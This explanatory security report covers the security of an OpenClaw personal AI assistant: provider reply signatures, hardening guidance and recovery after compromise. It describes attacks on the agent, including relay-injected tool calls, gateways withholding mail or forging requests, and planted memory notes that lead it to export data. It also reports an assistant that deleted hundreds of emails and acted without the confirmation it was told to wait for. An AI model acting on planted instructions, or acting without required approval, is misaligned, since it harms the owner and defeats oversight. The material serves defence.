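There is no evidence that any major provider signs its replies yet. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, none offered signatures for tool calls, and neither did the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Luo and colleagues described the same gap in May, and in July Fu and colleagues called on providers to close it. When Crosley revised his article on 2 October, he described provider signatures as not yet available. None of them published a survey of every provider, so they could have missed a recent or little-known feature.

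Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in one additional header of each reply and publish its key on its website. Existing software would ignore the header, so a provider could start without waiting for anyone else. Luo and colleagues reported the problem and a proposed fix to Anthropic and others.

Until a provider adopts something of this kind, an owner can't use sign-c or AEX to verify replies from a commercial model. An owner worried about relays can get much of the same assurance by connecting directly to the provider, because then no relay can change the reply.

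### Checking a signature on a machine the attacker controls

Signatures and enclaves protect replies between the provider and the owner's computer. The program that checks them runs on that computer, usually next to the gateway, so an attacker who controls the gateway's computer can switch the program off, give it a different key, or change a reply after the program approves it and before it reaches the screen. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* lists the owner's checking program among the parts that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold, and Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from their tests.

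The table compares what each protection could catch, judging by its design and assuming that the provider or relay operator has adopted it.

| What the attacker does | Allowlist or reviewer | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool call at the relay | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the answer's text at the relay | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the question at the relay | No | Yes | Yes, in the fields it covers | Yes |
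| Copies a password at the relay | No | With optional encryption | No | Yes |
| Removes an email at the gateway before the model receives it | No | No | No | No |
| Changes the text after the check, at the gateway or in the browser | No | No | No | No |

An attacker at the gateway doesn't always have to defeat the checking program. If he withholds the bank's email from the model, as in the case of the fraud alert, the provider signs the model's unaltered but mistaken answer. The checking program can't detect the omission, because it signed the request the gateway gave it. Signatures also don't help against someone who types instructions with the owner's login, or against an email that leads the model to make a harmful tool call, because in both cases the model really did produce the reply.

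If the checking program ran under a separate user account that the assistant couldn't modify, an intruder with only the owner's login would have to break into that account or get the gateway to bypass the program. That could delay the intruder, but the control page would still show whatever the gateway sent.

### What a separate device would add

A second device helps only if it receives something the gateway cannot forge, so opening Telegram or the control page on a phone is not enough.

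Suppose instead that the provider signs whole replies, and an app on the phone gets the provider's key directly from the provider. Guan's design lets someone other than the agent, such as an auditor, do the checking, so the phone could do it. The gateway would pass the signed reply to the app, which would verify it and show the text. An attacker at the gateway could no longer change "your bank has asked about a payment" to "nothing from your bank", because the altered reply would fail the check. The attacker could still withhold the reply, leaving the owner waiting.

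The attacker could still get around the check by sending the model his own request, telling it to answer that there was nothing from the bank. The provider would sign that answer like any other. To catch this, the app would have to examine the request as well as the reply. It could confirm that the request contained the owner's question, and a random number chosen by the phone would show that the request was new. But the request also contains the standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results from tools, and an app can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with those. The missing email would also remain a problem unless the phone fetched the mail itself.

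A separate device is more useful for approving actions. Some banks ask customers to confirm a payment in an app that shows the amount and the recipient. If the assistant tries to pay the builder and an attacker has changed the account number, the app shows the number the bank received. Neither the assistant nor the gateway produces that screen, so this protection works even when the attacker controls both. It also doesn't depend on model providers signing anything.

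The owner has to compare the number with one from a reliable source, such as the builder's paper invoice, not with the number the assistant gives. The assistant must also have no access to the phone, even with the owner's permission. Few owners would want to confirm every email this way, but they might accept it for payments and password changes, where one false instruction can do lasting damage.

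## Published guidance on closing access, limiting tools and recovering

OpenClaw's developers, several governments and Microsoft have published advice on controlling who reaches the gateway and what the assistant can do. An owner can control both, but can't make a model provider sign its replies. Some of the advice addresses flaws that researchers have demonstrated, while the rest is ordinary security practice that nobody seems to have tested on personal assistants.

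### Closing access to the gateway

| Advice | What supports it | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only local connections | Scans that found tens of thousands of reachable gateways | The owner needs another arrangement for remote use |
| Require a long random token | O'Reilly's eight open instances and Oasis Security's password guessing | Every device needs the token, and a new one whenever it changes |
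| List trusted proxies precisely | The reverse-proxy flaw and the forged-header flaw | More setup, and a mistake can lock the owner out |
| Approve new devices by hand | ClawJacked, in which the gateway registered a web page as a device | One extra step per device |
| Use a private network for remote access | General practice | Extra software on every device, and no access from a borrowed computer |
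| Install updates promptly | The flaws that OpenClaw's developers have repaired | Frequent interruptions, and some risk that an update breaks something |

Strangers could not have reached the gateways in those scans if the gateways had accepted only local connections. That restriction did not stop ClawJacked, which came through the owner's own browser, so the token matters even on a laptop that nobody else can connect to. OpenClaw's audit command warns about tokens and passwords shorter than 24 characters. Length alone is not enough, because a 24-character line from a song is much easier to guess than 24 random characters. Twenty-four random hexadecimal digits have 16<sup>24</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, possible combinations, and a program making a thousand guesses a second would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> years to try them all.

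OpenClaw's gateway now limits password guesses from web pages, including pages open on its own computer. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that a program already running on that computer can still open many connections and guess in parallel, because the gateway checks each guess before it delays the answer.

An owner who uses a reverse proxy has to list the proxy's address in the gateway's settings and set the proxy to overwrite the header that records where a visitor came from. If the proxy only adds to the header, it passes on whatever the visitor has written there. Current versions of the gateway reject logins through an unlisted proxy on the same computer. The rejected logins may be annoying after an update, but the owner will notice them.

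OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends the narrowest form of remote access that meets the owner's needs. A single owner can use an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes a distant gateway appear to be on the owner's computer. Another option is Tailscale Serve, which makes the control page available only to devices on the owner's private network. The runbook limits public internet exposure to rare, high-risk cases, and then only behind a proxy that checks each visitor's identity.

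A connection through an SSH tunnel arrives from the gateway's own computer, so it probably skips device approval, leaving the SSH login as the main check. With Tailscale Serve, the gateway can accept the owner's Tailscale identity instead of a token. The developers advise turning this off if untrusted programs may run on the gateway's computer.

Direct evidence supports updating, because an outsider could still use each repaired flaw against an old version. Keeping up with the updates takes a lot of attention, though. According to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's digital regulator, OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by 27 April 2026, or roughly four a week since November. Updating doesn't remove an intruder who already has access.

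Some official warnings describe older versions. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports a Chinese alert warning that remote access required no authentication, although the developers had made authentication the default in January. The alert may still have been accurate for owners who hadn't updated.

### Limiting what an intruder could do

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises owners to assume that an attacker may get in anyway. It recommends running the assistant on a separate physical computer or a dedicated virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

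A separate machine keeps the owner's other files and saved passwords away from an intruder who can run commands. The malicious-link flaw, which let an attacker run commands on the owner's computer, supports using one. Containers give less protection. The Chinese guidelines that Cui describes accept a container with proper isolation, but IMDA warns that a program can escape from one because containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. IMDA gives the same warning about virtual machines, but its reason applies better to containers because virtual machines normally have their own kernel.

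An owner who moves the assistant to a second machine has to buy or rent that machine and keep it updated. The assistant can no longer open the files on the owner's laptop, which is the purpose of the separation but also prevents some of the tasks people want an assistant to do. The owner also has to reach the assistant remotely, which makes the access settings more important.

Running an assistant on a separate machine doesn't protect online accounts. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* recounts that Summer Yue's assistant ran on a Mac mini but deleted hundreds of emails from her primary inbox. Microsoft and IMDA therefore also recommend accounts and tokens created only for the assistant. An owner could give it its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs. An intruder would then find those messages instead of the owner's whole inbox, but the owner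 would have to do some of the sorting the assistant was supposed to do.

O'Reilly found credentials in plain text, which is good evidence for keeping them out of the assistant's reach. IMDA recommends giving the assistant only placeholders, which a separate program replaces with real, short-lived tokens as each request leaves. An intruder then couldn't copy a mail token and use it elsewhere, but could still send mail through the assistant, because the program would insert the token. A company could reasonably set this up, but few individuals will want to maintain it at home.

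IMDA also prefers several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for programming, to a single agent with access to everything. Separating the roles limits the damage when a malicious email reaches one agent, but it helps less when an attacker takes over a gateway that runs them all. OpenClaw's developers recommend separate gateways, user accounts or computers where levels of trust differ.

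The suggested starting point for an exposed gateway limits the assistant mostly to messaging, forbids all commands and runs every conversation except the main one in a sandbox. The owner then loosens one setting at a time. Until then, the assistant can't do much of what OpenClaw is known for, and even harmless diagnostic commands fail. Anyone with the owner's login could loosen the settings, so these limits mainly help against people who can only message the assistant or plant text for it to read.

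Spending caps limit how much an attacker can spend on model use. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describe attacks that deliberately use up computing time or calls to a paid service. IMDA suggests limiting how often an agent can send requests. For an individual, a monthly cap at the model provider is simpler, and it is worth setting because of cases like the OpenAI key that strangers used to process 100 million tokens. However, the assistant may stop halfway through a job when it reaches the cap, and the cap doesn't limit purchases with a saved bank card.

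IMDA and the six agencies advise requiring a person's approval for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. IMDA adds that software outside the model should enforce this where possible, because a model can lose or bypass an instruction to get approval first. This has happened at least once, when Yue's assistant acted without confirmation after being told to wait for it.

Approving payments in a bank's app on a separate phone is safer than approving them through OpenClaw's own prompts, which an intruder at the gateway could falsify. However, each request interrupts the owner, and an owner who receives too many may stop reading them.

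IMDA recommends testing these limits by asking the assistant to do something it shouldn't be able to do. That takes little time and may reveal that a setting has no effect.

### Whether an assistant belongs on a work computer

Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer because, it argues, the assistant takes in both code and instructions from strangers and acts on them with the owner's credentials. Microsoft describes a plausible but hypothetical attack that begins with a malicious skill and ends with lasting control. IMDA cites a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by 16 February 2026.

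Microsoft sells the monitoring products it recommends alongside this advice, but others reach similar conclusions. The Chinese guidelines advise individuals not to install OpenClaw on everyday work computers. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations against using experimental agents like OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos says it would run OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data.

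OpenClaw's *Security* describes the program's defaults as conservative because the gateway normally accepts only local connections and most chat services require approval for an unknown sender. The developers write that owners who keep these defaults are "in good shape". IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration permissive by default. Each description fits part of the program, which is fairly strict about who can connect but lets the assistant run commands without asking. Strict login settings don't address Microsoft's objection, which mainly concerns what the assistant can do once it has received hostile text or code.

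O'Reilly has since become OpenClaw's security adviser, and his view is more cautious than the one in its documentation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he says there is "no perfectly secure set-up" and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his own business.

Companies also have to decide whether to ban OpenClaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing it on office devices, yet thousands of people attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* argues against a ban because employees may install it anyway. They don't need administrator rights, and its network traffic has no distinctive pattern, so a company may not find out. TechTarget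 still recommends running approved assistants on isolated machines, which is consistent with Microsoft's main point.

Fazulyanov objects in *Microsoft Says Don't Run OpenClaw on Your Workstation* that a dedicated virtual machine for every agent is unrealistic for most teams. He is promoting his own product as an alternative, but small teams may well find the extra machines a burden.

Nobody has published a comparison of break-ins on ordinary and isolated computers, so the size of the benefit from isolation is unknown. Microsoft still has the better argument when the computer holds company credentials, because researchers have shown that an attacker could get from the assistant to the computer it runs on. The argument is weaker for a spare laptop with nothing else on it, which is already close to what Microsoft recommends.

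The official advice is also stricter about data than many owners will expect. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) advises individuals to keep passwords, financial records and personal information out of its reach. An owner who followed this advice would not let the assistant read a mailbox containing letters from the bank, so it couldn't answer "any mail from the bank?" IMDA acknowledges that safety and usefulness conflict, and asks owners to accept the risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default. A researcher quoted by Goldman (2026) says the average user might do better to stay away for now.

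### Recovering an assistant with mail and shell access

Suppose the owner finds in the sent-mail folder a message they didn't write, telling a customer to pay into a new bank account. The assistant can send mail and has shell access, so it can run commands on its computer.

The owner starts by disconnecting the assistant. Yue's experience is a reason not to rely on telling it to stop. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends stopping the gateway, limiting it to local connections and restricting the chat services. Unplugging the network cable is quicker if the computer is nearby. If the gateway runs on a rented server, the owner can usually cut its connection from the hosting company's website.

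The computer should stay on for now, because OpenClaw stores its logs in a temporary folder by default, and IMDA warns that they disappear when the computer restarts. The owner should copy the logs, stored conversations, configuration, memory files and skills to an external disk. The copy also needs protection, because it may contain tokens that still work.

Sources differ on whether to save this evidence before revoking credentials. OpenClaw's developers recommend revoking credentials first, and a thief can keep using a stolen token until someone cancels it. Solomon Neas' *Agent Incident Runbook* recommends saving the evidence first, because people in a hurry may delete the only transcript that explains what happened. Copying a few folders should take only minutes, so an owner working alone can usually do that first. But if a customer may be about to send money, calling them is more urgent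 than either.

The owner then revokes credentials from a clean device, since malware on the assistant's computer could record a new password as the owner types it. The mail account comes first because password resets arrive there. The credentials for the gateway, the chat services and the model provider come next. If the intruder had shell access, the owner also changes passwords saved in a browser, because the intruder could have read them. The owner should also check that the old credentials no longer work, because an old token can remain in a forgotten settings file.

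Changing the mail password alone could leave the intruder with several ways back in. Microsoft lists new OAuth consents, scheduled tasks, changed instructions and permanently approved tools among them. An OAuth consent lets an app use an account without its password, so the app may keep its access after the password changes. The intruder may also have paired a device with the gateway or linked one to a chat account. The owner therefore removes every unfamiliar device, session and connected app, and checks the mailbox for rules that forward messages elsewhere.

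Next, the owner inspects the copied memory files, skills and scheduled tasks on a clean computer. Planted instructions may not look suspicious. IMDA gives an example of two notes, one with an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the other with an instruction to export any such collection to an external backup. Each could be a sensible preference, but an assistant that follows both sends the data to the attacker. An owner who isn't sure about a note should discard it.

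The stored conversations then have to agree with the mail provider's records, which the owner opens directly from the clean device.

| Assistant's stored history | Mail provider's records | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The message was sent | The message was sent | The owner's request, planted text, an intruder's instruction or an altered reply |
| No mention of the message | The message was sent | Someone used a copied token or edited the history |
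| The message was sent | No such message | Someone deleted it, or the mail tool failed |
| No mail from the bank | Mail from the bank arrived | Someone withheld it, or the assistant missed it |

If the provider records the IP address behind each login or message, an unfamiliar address would suggest that someone copied a token. The provider's records may not show which messages the intruder read, so the owner should assume the intruder read everything the assistant could open.

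The owner can't settle these questions by asking the assistant, because an intruder could have edited both the history the model relies on and its answer. Even with an intact history, the model might give a plausible reason for a tool call it never made. Logs on the same computer can be unreliable too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a compromised agent can alter logs, and that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity can look legitimate in them. They advise isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, but the owner would have had to set this up before the intrusion.

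The owner can now use the provider's list of sent messages to warn contacts more precisely. The warning should give the dates and tell people to ignore any changed payment details. Anyone who received a fraudulent request should get a phone call if possible, because they now have reason to distrust email from this address.

Microsoft and IMDA recommend rebuilding the assistant after a compromise. Restarting it would leave altered files in place. Because this intruder had shell access, the owner should reinstall the whole operating system. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore extends the advice to the assistant's memory and, where relevant, other services it used.

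Microsoft notes that owners can back up OpenClaw's working folder without its credentials, but a copy made after the break-in could restore the attacker's notes. If the owner can't establish when the attacker first got in, it is safer to start with an empty memory and new credentials, and to set the assistant's preferences again.
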